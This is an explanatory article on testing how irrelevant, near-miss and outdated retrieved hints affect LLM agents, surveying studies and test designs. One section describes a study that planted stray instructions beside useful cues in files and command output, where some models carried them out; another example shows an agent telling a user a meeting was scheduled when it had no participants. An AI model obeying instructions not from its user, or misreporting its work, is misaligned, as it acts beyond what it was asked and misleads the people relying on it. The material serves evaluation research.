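# How irrelevant retrieved context affects the task success of LLM agents

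## What it means for an agent to ignore a retrieved hint

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes a continuation of the text it receives, called the prompt. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop. The model picks an action, such as a click, a command or a search, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. The loop repeats until the model gives an answer or runs out of steps. Developers often also connect the agent to a store of text containing manuals, notes from earlier runs, and written procedures for recurring kinds of task, called skills. A search program, the retriever, picks a few items from the store and adds them to the prompt. Each item added this way is a retrieved hint.

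Developers add hints because they often help. But no hint store covers every task, so an agent will eventually receive a hint that is irrelevant to its task or that almost fits. The agent then does best to proceed roughly as if it had not received the hint. How well agents do this depends a good deal on the measure used.

Suppose a user asks a web agent how many dollars one pound bought on a certain date, according to the Bank of England. The agent has no stored procedure for the Bank of England's site, but it has one for the European Central Bank (ECB), and the retriever returns that. This is a real procedure from *EconSkills* (Quan and Liu, 2026), written by a language model from a run that had found the right answer. Its steps are to open the ECB's page of euro reference rates, go to the page for the currency, set both ends of the date range to the requested date, switch from the chart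 to a table, and read the rate to four decimal places. The first of its listed preconditions is that the task asks for a euro rate from the ECB.

An agent that compares the preconditions with its task will drop the procedure and go to the Bank of England. An agent that follows the steps ends up on the wrong site, looking at dollars per euro. It could divide that rate by pounds per euro and get a figure very close to the Bank of England's, but the run would still fail because the automatic check in Quan and Liu's benchmark passes a run only if the answer contains the correct value and the browser finishes on the right site. An agent can ignore a hint in the sense that matters here and still use part of it. For example, the procedure warns against silently using the previous day's rate when the date falls on a non-business day, which is good advice on any central bank's site.

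### Why the retriever returns something anyway

Most retrievers score every item in the store for its similarity to the task and return the top k, where k is a number the developer has fixed in advance. A common way to compute the score is to turn each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and then take the cosine of the angle between the task's list and the item's. The retriever returns k items however low their scores are, even when none of them is useful.

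A developer could set a minimum score, but *SkillMem* (2026), which describes a system for supplying skills to groups of cooperating agents, reports that even a small positive cut-off left a large majority of questions with no skill and understated the benefit of skills. With the cut-off at zero, every question got a skill. The score is also a poor guide to whether a skill fits the task. *Learning by Doing* (2026) points out that similarity of topic can bring back a skill whose preconditions the task does not meet, as happened with the two central banks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) separates retrieval, which cuts a large store down to a few candidates, from selection, which determines which candidate to use. If a developer has built only retrieval, the agent has to select a skill in the middle of its task.

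*JEF-Hinter* (Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a hint system depends on what its store contains. A language model reads records of earlier runs, including failed ones, and writes short pieces of advice, each stored with a one-sentence description of the situation it suits. The retriever can fetch the top k hints once at the start, using the task's goal as the query, or fetch new ones at every step, using a summary of the run so far. Fetching at every step requires an extra model call each time.

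Nekoei and colleagues tested two settings. In the same-task setting, the hints come from earlier runs of the same task with different details, such as sorting the same kind of list by other columns. In the other-task setting, they remove the task's own hints from the store, and the retriever still returns k hints, which are the best matches among those for other tasks.

Hints taken from other tasks can still help. On WorkArena-L1, a set of office tasks in business software, agents given such hints did clearly better than agents given none, while on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the differences were within the noise. A hint for one task can fit another because the tasks may share steps, as when sorting and filtering a list involve many of the same clicks. Testers therefore can't assume that a hint will be unhelpful just because it came from a different task.

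### Unrelated, near-miss and outdated

Unrelated text has no connection to the task. For the exchange-rate question, a page on pruning apple trees would be an example. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) went further and used strings of random letters, which have no content.

A near-miss hint resembles the task and does not fit it, like the ECB procedure.

An outdated hint was once correct for the task but no longer is. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a small calendar service that stored a meeting's invitees in a field named "attendees". After an agent successfully scheduled a meeting, the researchers renamed the field "guests" and asked for another meeting. In one run, the agent wrote "attendees" again. The service accepted the request but dropped the unrecognised field, so the agent told the user that the meeting was scheduled when the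 stored meeting had no participants.

These three kinds require different amounts of work from the agent. It can recognise unrelated text by reading it, but to recognise a near miss it has to compare the hint with the wording of the task. An outdated hint matches the task, so the agent can detect the problem only by checking the tool as it is now.

### Two meanings of robustness

People who call an agent robust to unhelpful hints can mean that its success rate, the share of runs that pass the automatic check, does not fall when the hints go in. They can also mean that each task keeps the outcome it had at baseline, that is, with the same agent and no added text. The second is a much stronger claim. Ten invented tasks are enough to show the gap:

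| Tasks | Without the hint | With the hint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | success | success | none |
| 5 and 6 | success | failure | two losses |
| 7 and 8 | failure | success | two gains |
| 9 and 10 | failure | failure | none |
| Success rate | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | none |

Four of the ten tasks changed outcome, but the success rate stayed the same. A manager with a large mixed workload, where every task counts the same, might not mind, but a clerk who needs task 5 done every morning can no longer rely on the agent for it.

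One run per cell is thin evidence, of course, since an agent that repeats a task with nothing changed does not always get the same result. It is better to think of each task i as having a probability of success, and to write Δᵢ for the change in that probability when the hint goes in. With N tasks, the two meanings become two averages:

- average change = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N
- instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

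If the outcomes in the table were certain, the average change would be 0 but the instability would be 0.4, because gains and losses cancel in the average change and add up in the instability. An average change of zero therefore doesn't guarantee zero instability, although zero instability does guarantee an average change of zero.

Zhang and colleagues defined instability this way and measured it on single exam questions that required no actions. They collected 20 answers per question without the random letters and 20 with them. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's average change was 0.0 percentage points and its instability was 4.3 points, after they subtracted what chance alone would produce. The newer GPT-5.5 had an average change of +0.3 points and an instability of 2.4 points, so the random letters still affected its answers, but less than they affected GPT-4.1's.

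Nekoei and colleagues gave a web agent pages of software documentation, often only loosely related to the task, and tried eight ways of searching for the pages. Average success ranged from 0.59 to 0.64, compared with 0.61 without documentation. They conclude that the agent can generally disregard irrelevant context, "even if individual successes and failures shift across tasks". The results given with this conclusion are all averages, so they support the claim that the agent can generally disregard irrelevant context but don't show how much outcomes shifted on individual tasks.

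### The school-mathematics experiment

The modern form of the test dates from *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which added an irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. In one example, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24 with or without the added sentence, which is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. The researchers varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned a person from the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the others. This produced a collection of 58,052 problems, named GSM-IC, and they used 4,000 of them in their experiments.

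With one worked example in its prompt, code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of those with the extra sentence. It solved 63.1% when the sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was off-topic, an early sign that irrelevant text does more harm when it is close to the topic.

Shi and colleagues also used a stricter count, in which a problem is solved only if the model gets every version right, and the score was 6%. This measure is close to robustness in the second sense, though a little harsh. With about 40 versions of each problem, a model that got each version right 97% of the time, independently, would get all 40 right for only about 30% of problems. The experiment also had little chance of finding gains, because the researchers had chosen problems that at least one of their methods could already solve, and a model that starts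 at 95% has little room to improve.

They recommended two remedies. Sampling 20 answers and taking the majority raised the 72.4% to 88.1%. On its own, an instruction that the model should feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised it to 77.8%. Even the best combination of methods solved every version of only 45% of the problems.

OpenAI replaced these models long ago, so the percentages don't describe current ones. The test design is still useful: researchers run the same problems with and without added text that cannot change the right answer, then compare the results. By 2026 this kind of test was showing differences between models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) found that gpt-4o-mini failed on school problems with irrelevant context that gemini-2.5-flash handled cleanly, though neither model is current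 now.

### What changes when the model is an agent

*Caution for the Environment* (2024) applied the idea to agents that operate a computer screen. It divides screen content into what serves the user's goal and distractions that suggest another goal, and it labels each possible action as correct, distracted or other. Mistakes can then be identified at the step where the agent makes them, before there is a final result to grade. The models of 2024 have also long been superseded, but evaluating each step is the right approach for agents, because they differ in two ways from a model that answers a single question.

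First, an agent can check a hint by opening the page, reading the current documentation, or fetching the meeting it has just stored to see who is in it. This should help agents ignore bad hints, but it mostly did not in the calendar experiment by Xu and colleagues, because agents with earlier experience rarely checked. They could have found the current documentation with one search. When only the documentation listed the fields, agents with no earlier experience searched it in every run before writing anything. Agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, did so in at most 6% of runs.

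With complete documentation, agents with no experience succeeded in 88 to 100% of tasks, depending on how the tool had changed and where the change was visible. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26 to 49%. In these runs, the experience came from an earlier task in the same conversation, but agents also failed this way when it came from retrieved notes and skills. Several of the six models were small and fast, and stronger agents may check more often.

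The second difference hurts the agent: a bad hint that misdirects it early on uses up steps and affects everything it reads afterwards. Quan and Liu allow 30 steps per task, and saw runs in which a roughly relevant skill kept the agent on the wrong page after it had stopped making progress. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that tools and planning improved a model's results on clean inputs but worsened them on inputs with distractors.

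Studies of agent failure in general suggest why. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs and found that after a first mistake the agent went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of them. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if it followed a wrong step as if it followed a correct one. Some of that difference must come from hard tasks, which produce wrong steps throughout, but the difference is very large.

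Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because every run in the sample failed, the sample cannot show how often a check prevents failure.

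Whether an agent recovers also depends on the feedback it gets from its environment. Rahman and colleagues found that agents repairing software often recovered from mistakes they had not noticed while reasoning, because the feedback they got exposed them. The agent on the ECB's site gets no such feedback, since the page loads, the date field accepts the date, and a plausible number appears in the table.

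## Choosing the unhelpful text to test with

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 74.8 on a set of retail customer-service tasks when Lee and colleagues added nothing to its prompt. Its score fell to 70.4 with random documents in front of the task, and to 25.2 with text that looked relevant but didn't help. A tester who tried only the random documents would call this agent fairly robust and miss the much larger drop.

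So the result depends heavily on the text, and the choice should start from what the agent's store is likely to return.

| Text | When an agent receives it in use | What a drop in success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | The store has nothing on the subject, and the retriever returns its top k items anyway | Extra text of any sort throws the agent off |
| Near miss | The store covers the subject but not this task | The agent does not check whether a hint fits |
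| Outdated | The store covers the task, and the tool or website has changed since | The agent does not check whether a fitting hint still holds |

Unrelated text is the easiest to produce and usually the easiest to ignore. An agent needs to be able to ignore it, but passing this test is little evidence that the agent can handle near misses, which a working retriever will return far more often.

### A score for how distracting a passage is

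Two texts that both count as near misses for the same task can do very different amounts of harm. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured this difference for models that answer questions from retrieved passages.

Take a question q and a passage p that does not contain the answer. The prompt shows the model both, tells it to answer only from the passage, and tells it to write NO-RESPONSE if the answer is not there. The correct reply is therefore NO-RESPONSE, and the distracting effect is the probability that the model writes something else:

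DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

The model does not have to write anything for this. At each position in a text, a language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Amiraz and colleagues place NO-RESPONSE at the end of the prompt, as if the model had already replied, and run the model over the whole text once. They then take the probability the model gave to the first token of NO-RESPONSE and subtract it from one.

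As an invented example, suppose only three tokens have a real chance of coming next: the first token of NO-RESPONSE, with a raw score of 3, and the first tokens of two film titles, with scores of 1 and 0. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and divides each by the total of 23.8. The probability of NO-RESPONSE is 20.1 / 23.8 = 0.84, so the distracting effect is 0.16. If another passage raises the first film title's score from 1 to 5, the total becomes 169.5, the probability of NO-RESPONSE falls to 0.12, and the distracting effect rises to 0.88.

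One question in the study is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. One irrelevant passage describes the common misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. This passage has a distracting effect of 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model with three billion parameters. Another passage, about different Willie Nelson songs in different films, has an effect of 0.02 for the same model. When Falcon-3-3B, another small model, received the passage with the right answer followed by the one about the misconception, it answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

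The researchers used seven open models, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters, to score passages for four sets of questions. Some passages came from a retriever. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others, which were of four types: passages that discuss a related topic, describe a hypothetical situation with a different answer, mention a wrong answer and deny it, or present a wrong answer as uncertain.

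The irrelevant passages that the retriever ranked highest were the most distracting, and passages further down the ranking were steadily less so. Adding a re-ranker, a second model that re-orders the first results, made the top irrelevant passages even more distracting. This makes sense because an irrelevant passage that a good search system ranks highly has a good chance of misleading the model that reads it. Developers who improve their retriever should therefore expect fewer irrelevant passages, but the remaining ones will be more distracting.

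Among the written passages, those on a related topic were the least distracting on average. The other kinds all gave the model a wrong answer to the question, so a wrong answer seems to distract more than a related topic does. No single method was enough to find the most distracting passages, since retrieval with re-ranking supplied them for about 52% of questions and other methods supplied them for the rest.

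To test whether the score predicts errors, Amiraz and colleagues put the passage with the right answer back into the prompt, along with one irrelevant passage. An irrelevant passage with a distracting effect below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and one above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. For the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 80.1% with the weak distractor and to 75.2% with the strong one.

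The figures from Amiraz and colleagues support only a weaker version of their conclusion that the effect is a property of the passage and depends little on the model. The rank correlations between pairs of models run from 0.47 to 0.76, so any one passage can rank quite differently on two models. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage scores 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. A tester should therefore compute the score on the model that the agent will use.

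The score also rises when a model fails to follow instructions. Nearly all text scored as distracting for Falcon-3-3B, largely because the model often didn't follow the instruction to write NO-RESPONSE. The shortcut of reading one token's probability works only if the model answers immediately. For a model that reasons first, a tester can collect 20 replies and count the abstentions, which measures the same thing but takes more compute.

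The idea should also work for agents, although the study tested only question answering. The tester shows the model a task and a hint, asks it to write NO-RESPONSE if the hint does not fit the task, and records how often it writes something else. For the exchange-rate question, that rate would presumably be close to 0 with the page on pruning apple trees and much higher with the European Central Bank procedure.

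### The claim that random documents help

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that two of the same researchers worked on, reported a much more surprising result. Adding random documents to the prompt could raise a model's accuracy by up to 35%. If that held in general, a tester could not use unrelated text as a neutral comparison for near misses, because the unrelated text would itself affect accuracy.

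The experiment used real questions from Google searches and a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each prompt contained the passage with the answer, plus a varying number of other passages. Some of these were top search results without the answer, and others were picked from the store at random. The models were small and compressed to save memory, and their replies were limited to 15 tokens.

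Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiment and got the same pattern. With only the right passage, Llama 2 answered 56.5% of questions correctly. Adding ten look-alike passages lowered accuracy to 37.1%. Adding fourteen random passages instead raised it to 58.7%, but only when the right passage stood directly before the question. When the right passage stood farthest from the question, random passages lowered accuracy to between 31% and 47%.

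They then tried newer models and found that most of the gain came from a drop in failed outputs. Llama 3 answered 14.6% of questions correctly with the right passage alone and 68.7% with twelve random passages added. With the right passage alone, 73.6% of its outputs were placeholder text copied from the instruction, such as a row of blanks followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". In other runs, the 15-token limit cut off the answer, or the model declined to answer, as the prompt allowed, even though the answer was in the text. Under the original settings, these failures were more common with few passages than with many, so adding passages appeared to help.

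Mazuryk and colleagues corrected the set-up by using the chat format that each model expects, allowing 100 tokens, and removing the odd restrictions from the instruction. Llama 3 then answered 87.0% of questions correctly with the right passage alone and 85.1% with fourteen random passages added. Across five models, the random passages lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Qwen2.5 still gained about 2 points under a different wording of the instruction, so the effect can still occur, but there is now little support for the general claim that random passages improve accuracy.

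If an agent fails many baseline runs because it doesn't submit its answer in the required format, any added text that happens to prompt it to use that format will look like a useful hint. A tester should read a sample of the failed baseline runs before adding anything.

### NoisyBench

NoisyBench, a benchmark Lee and colleagues released in January 2026, compares several kinds of unhelpful text on the same questions, which come from eleven existing datasets. Three contain questions about retrieved documents, three test reasoning, two test tool use in retail and airline customer service, and three test what the researchers call alignment. Of the alignment datasets, two cover self-awareness and survival instinct, and the third, BBQ, tests for social bias.

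Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four conditions: alone, after a random document, after a random chat between other people and a chatbot, and after a "hard negative", which is text that looks relevant but doesn't help. For the questions about documents, the hard negatives came with the original datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote other hard negatives, and a model checked each of these twice, first that it did not change the correct answer and then that it did not give the answer away. These checks removed 2.7% of the samples.

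These are some of the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Test | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Airline customer service | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Questions across documents (MultihopRAG) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
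| Social bias (BBQ) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Average of all eleven tests | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |

On average, hard negatives did the most harm to each of the seven models that Lee and colleagues tested. But in the airline tasks they did slightly less harm than the random text, and in mathematics all three conditions did about the same amount of harm.

In the retail row, random documents lowered the score by 4 points and random chats by 35, so the kind of unrelated text also matters. The retail task is itself a conversation with a customer, so the model may treat an unrelated chat as part of it, which it would not do with an encyclopedia article. Length may also have contributed, since the random chats were the longest of the added texts. Whatever the reason, a developer whose agent keeps old conversations in its prompt should test with unrelated conversations as well as unrelated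 documents.

In all of these comparisons, a drop from the baseline combines the effect of irrelevant content with the effect of a much longer prompt, because most of the added texts exceed 12,000 tokens and the baseline has no added text.

The scoring rules also differ between rows, so the same distraction can lower the score much more in one row than in another. For the customer-service tasks, Lee and colleagues used pass^k, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all k attempts. For the other datasets they used pass@k, which counts a question if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If distraction lowers the chance of success in a single attempt from 80% to 60% and k is 4, the pass^k score falls from 41% to 13%, while the pass@k score falls from 99.8% to 97.4%.

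Tools and planning helped the models on clean prompts but hurt them with all three kinds of added text. According to the researchers, this happens because the agent takes the distractor as evidence, builds it into its plan, and then calls the retriever again because of it, which brings in more irrelevant text.

When they sorted the added texts into five groups by similarity to the question, accuracy fell and the models' reasoning grew longer as similarity rose. However, *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) reports that unhelpful documents at every level of similarity made an older model's answers worse, with no obvious link between similarity and the size of the drop. The passages about Willie Nelson also show that two texts on the same subject can differ enormously in how much they mislead. Similarity is therefore convenient for finding candidate near misses, but it is a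 poor measure of how misleading they are.

### What is behind the 80% figure

The NoisyBench paper's headline result is a performance drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models". The figure is calculated correctly, but three things about it are easy to miss.

The average for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest model in the study, fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro's largest drop was 38.3%.

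It is also a relative drop. The model lost 26.1 points, which is 80.6% of the 32.4 it started with.

The average is a harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so it stays close to the lowest scores. For scores of 80 and 2, the ordinary average is 41 and the harmonic mean is 3.9. The 8B model's retail score fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and the reciprocal of 0.8 makes up 72% of the sum. Leaving out the retail column changes the drop in the average from 81% to 51%. The model's ordinary average over all eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a relative drop of 45%.

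The same recalculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a fall from 80.2 to 57.0, or 29% instead of 38%. An average loss of 23 points is still serious, and the ranking of the conditions does not change, but "up to 80%" is misleading about what happens to a strong model.

Another claim does not match the paper's own results. Lee and colleagues write that merely random text makes models misaligned, citing the social-bias test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0 to 33.7. In their results table, both lower scores are for hard negatives, which are written to resemble the question. The two models scored 90.0 and 87.0 with random documents, and 84.0 and 85.0 with random chats, so random text lowered the scores by 4 to 10 points.

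Other results in the table give the broader claim some support. On the survival-instinct questions, random chats lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7, and random documents lowered the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 84.7 to 49.5.

### Stray instructions in the files an agent reads

An agent also encounters unhelpful text while it works, in the files and command outputs it reads. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) studied this with command-line agents in *No More, No Less*. They started from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and removed a necessary piece of information, the cue, from the user's request. They then put the cue in a file or command output that the agent would naturally read, and placed an irrelevant instruction, the distractor, beside it.

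In one task, the user wants a database's missing records. The cue explains that the database's log file is corrupted and that there should be eleven records. The distractor asks the agent to save the operating system's kernel version to a file. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all used the cue. Opus 4.7 noted that the distractor had not come from the user and did not follow it. GPT-5.5 treated the distractor as an extra requirement, and Gemini 3.1 Pro carried it out first.

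The database task could still pass its check in all three cases, because the distractors never interfere with the main task. The success rate alone would therefore not have shown the difference. Mavali and colleagues detected it by designing every distractor so that following it leaves a trace, such as a new file.

Cue utilization is how often the agent solves the task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it can solve with full instructions. Distraction resistance is how often it leaves a distractor alone after seeing it. GPT-5.5 reached 85% on cue utilization and 27% on distraction resistance, Opus 4.7 77% and 94%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75% and 12%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 solve almost the same share of the original tasks (73% and 70%), so general ability does not predict resistance.

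They then varied the distractors to see what made them hard to reject:

- **Relevance to the task.** MiniMax-M2.7, an open model, resisted 88% of distractors that had nothing to do with the task, 68% of those that matched the surrounding files, and 50% of those that matched the task itself. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend.
- **A useful cue beside it.** With the cue present, the two models followed the distractor 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when it stood alone.
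- **Where it appears.** Agents followed 66% of distractors in command output, 53% in comments in program code and 73% in data files. In images, video and other binary files they followed only 11%, probably because they could not read them reliably.

The finding about cues is relevant to retrieved hints because a bad hint, like the European Central Bank procedure, usually contains some good advice. If good advice makes the bad advice next to it more credible, then a near miss that a tester writes from scratch, with nothing useful in it, will be easier to reject than those in a real store.

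A distractor in this study is a command to do something extra, while a hint is advice on how to do the task, so the percentages may not apply to hints. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are the strongest models tested in any of this section's studies. None of the studies covers the leading models of late 2026, and the results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 differ too much to support a guess about how newer models would do.

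### Outdated and incomplete guidance

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment using questions that come with numbered statements. The prompt explains that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one about the same fact. For each of 74 questions, the model saw the current statement and three unrelated ones. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact and changed nothing else.

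Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6%, and that of the newer and larger Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 cases where the swap turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model gave the obsolete value.

However, the obsolete values were often true in the real world. One "current" statement names Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the "obsolete" one names Pierre Beaumarchais, who did write it. The models may have been relying on their training data. Using invented people and places would separate the two explanations.

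This kind of test can be too easy for stronger models. In *When Context Changes* (2026), the prompt marked an old value as obsolete. Qwen2.5-7B still answered with the old value in 15% of prompts when that value was far from the question and in 37% when it was near. GPT-4o, a stronger model but now an old one, never did so in 600 prompts of either type.

Real stores seldom label their outdated items, and Xu and colleagues tested this situation with their calendar and similar services. Agents succeeded in 46% of new tasks after one earlier task on the old version of a tool, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. Agents whose earlier tasks were on the current version succeeded in 97 to 100%, so the amount of experience did no harm in itself.

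In another part of the study, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, for example that priority runs from 1 to 4 but not which end is urgent. Agents succeeded in 63% of these tasks without experience, 100% with valid experience, and 23% with outdated experience. A test of outdated hints should therefore include the same hints while they are still valid, to measure how much they helped before the change as well as how much they hurt after it.

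Xu and colleagues also found that the results depend on who writes the outdated text. When they wrote the record of the earlier task themselves and included a step in which the agent checks its result, agents succeeded in 88% of the new tasks, compared with 46% when the record came from the agent's own work. The agents had copied the checking step along with everything else. Hand-written records tend to be tidier than real ones, which can hide the problem the test is meant to find.

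Guidance can also be correct but incomplete. In *Beyond Blind Following*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) test agents on such guidance, and on guidance that is outdated or meant for another context, in a benchmark called MIRAGE. A program generates the navigation, cooking and game environments and varies how accurate and relevant the guidance is. The researchers also test agents on realistic websites, using noisy or underspecified instructions taken from demonstrations, and report critical failures in current agents.

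A tester can vary accuracy and relevance separately. To vary accuracy, they can take a correct procedure for the Bank of England's site and remove one step, then two. To vary relevance, they can keep all the steps and move the procedure to less and less similar sites. The point at which the agent starts to fail is more informative than a single pass or fail.

### Putting the test texts together

The best source of near misses is usually the agent's own retriever, searching a store without the task's own hints, as in the other-task setting of Nekoei and colleagues. The top-ranked hints are the ones the agent would receive in practice, and the results of Amiraz and colleagues suggest that they are also among the most distracting.

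Each hint then needs to be confirmed as unhelpful, because some hints from other tasks do help. Amiraz and colleagues discarded any passage that contained or implied the answer. For an agent, the equivalent is to discard any hint whose steps would bring the run closer to passing the automatic check. A second model can screen the hints first, and a person should read a sample.

The unrelated text should match the near misses in length and form. If the near miss is a 300-word procedure with preconditions and numbered steps, the unrelated text should be one too, for example on pruning apple trees. A difference in success between the two then comes from how well the hint appears to fit the task. If the unrelated text were a page of random letters, the agent might just be responding to the format.

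Outdated hints are best made as Xu and colleagues made theirs, by keeping the text from a successful run and changing the tool.

Finally, the tester has to decide whether to use typical hints or the worst ones. A random sample of what the retriever returns estimates how the agent will do in ordinary use. Picking the hints with the highest distracting effect shows how badly the agent can do, and reveals weaknesses in fewer runs. But the success rate on hand-picked hints will be lower than what users experience, so anyone who publishes it should explain how they picked the hints.

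## Comparing success with and without the text

Once the texts are ready, the tester runs the agent on the same tasks with and without them, keeping the model version, tools, step limit, surrounding instructions and automatic check the same. Quan and Liu placed every hint at the same point in the prompt and did not change the agent's settings, so a difference in success between two of their conditions comes from the hint or from chance.

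Live websites make this harder, because a site can change between runs. Four of the correct answers in Quan and Liu's benchmark had changed on the official websites. Quan and Liu corrected these using a fixed list, which they wrote without referring to the results of any condition. Running the conditions side by side also helps. If a tester does all the baseline runs one week and the hint runs the next, a site redesign in between will look like an effect of the hints.

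### Four conditions and what they separate

Two conditions are enough to show that a hint lowers success, but they don't show why. A fuller test has four:

| Condition | Example for the exchange-rate question |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The task alone |
| Fitting hint | A procedure for the Bank of England's site |
| Near-miss hint | The procedure for the European Central Bank's site |
| Unrelated text of equal length | A procedure for pruning apple trees |

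The total effect of a near miss then splits into two parts:

near miss − nothing = (unrelated − nothing) + (near miss − unrelated)

The first bracket measures the effect of adding any text of that length and layout, and the second measures the effect of the near miss's content. Suppose success is 60% with no added text, 58% with the pruning procedure and 50% with the central bank procedure. The extra text then accounts for 2 of the 10 percentage points lost, and advice that seems to fit accounts for the other 8.

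A test of bad hints also needs a fitting hint, because an agent that never reads its hints would otherwise pass perfectly, despite being useless as a retrieval-augmented agent. If the fitting hint raises success and the near miss does not change it, the agent is telling them apart. If neither changes success, the tester has learned very little.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) compared three of the four conditions on 56 data-science tasks, such as cleaning a table or writing a database query. A language model wrote one skill for each of four kinds of task. The unrelated text was a skill about office supplies, with the same layout as the real skill and a length within 1% of it. Nine model set-ups from 2024 and 2025 attempted every task three times, and Huang counted a task as solved if at least two attempts passed.

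The models solved 68.3% of tasks with nothing added, 67.5% with the skill and 66.9% with the office-supply text. In the equation, the skill's total effect of −0.8 points is the sum of −1.4 for the extra text and +0.6 for the content. The uncertainty interval for each of these differences includes zero, so the split illustrates the calculation but is weak evidence about skills. The models also answered in a single response, without tools, so they were not agents in the full sense.

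Huang acknowledges that the study included no skill known to work, so it can't show whether its tasks would have revealed the benefit of a good one. That benefit can be large on SkillsBench, a benchmark in which each task comes with its own skill package. In the runs that *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) analyses, the average score rose from 26.5% without the skills to 44.1% with them. But the score fell in 206 of the 1,531 combinations of task and model set-up, so even a relevant skill can do harm.

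Unrelated text has to come from a different activity. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) describes a test of a published skill for news writing. The control text, which was meant to have no effect, was general advice on news writing that left out every rule the check looked for. With one model, wording that the check looked for still appeared in 15 of 43 news briefs with the control text, compared with 1 without it. A control on the same activity can show whether specific rules add anything to general advice, but it can't replace text that has no effect.

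### The EconSkills experiment

EconSkills is the published experiment that comes closest to testing whether an agent can ignore a near miss. Its tasks are 360 questions whose answers are on official websites, such as those of central banks and national statistics offices. The agent runs on gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. GPT-5, a larger model, wrote the 50 skills. It based each skill on a run that had solved one task, and replaced details such as the date or the country with placeholders.

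Quan and Liu first tested whether the skills help when they fit the task. For each skill, they took two new tasks of the same kind, for example the same statistic for another year, and ran each of these 100 tasks three times per condition. Success rose from 41.0% without a skill to 49.3% with the fitting skill. When the agent succeeded both with and without the skill, it took 2.4 fewer steps on average with it. They excluded failed runs from the step count because these often use all 30 steps, and including them would mix speed with success.

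A third condition gave the agent the raw record of a successful run on the sibling task, with the final answer removed. Success fell to 7.0%, and the agent stopped after 8 steps on average, compared with 20 steps with no text. The record did more damage than anything else in the study, even though it came from the right website and almost the right task. This shows that a closely related text can be far worse than none, but it doesn't show what caused the damage, because the record differs from the skill in length and format as well as in its leftover details.

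The other half of the study is about choosing from the library. The agent attempted all 360 tasks once in each of five conditions:

- It received no skill.
- It received all 50 skills.
- It received the five skills that ranked as most relevant by name and purpose.
- It received five skills picked at random.
- It received one skill, with a note that the skill might be incomplete, outdated or mismatched and that the agent should ignore it if it didn't fit the page.

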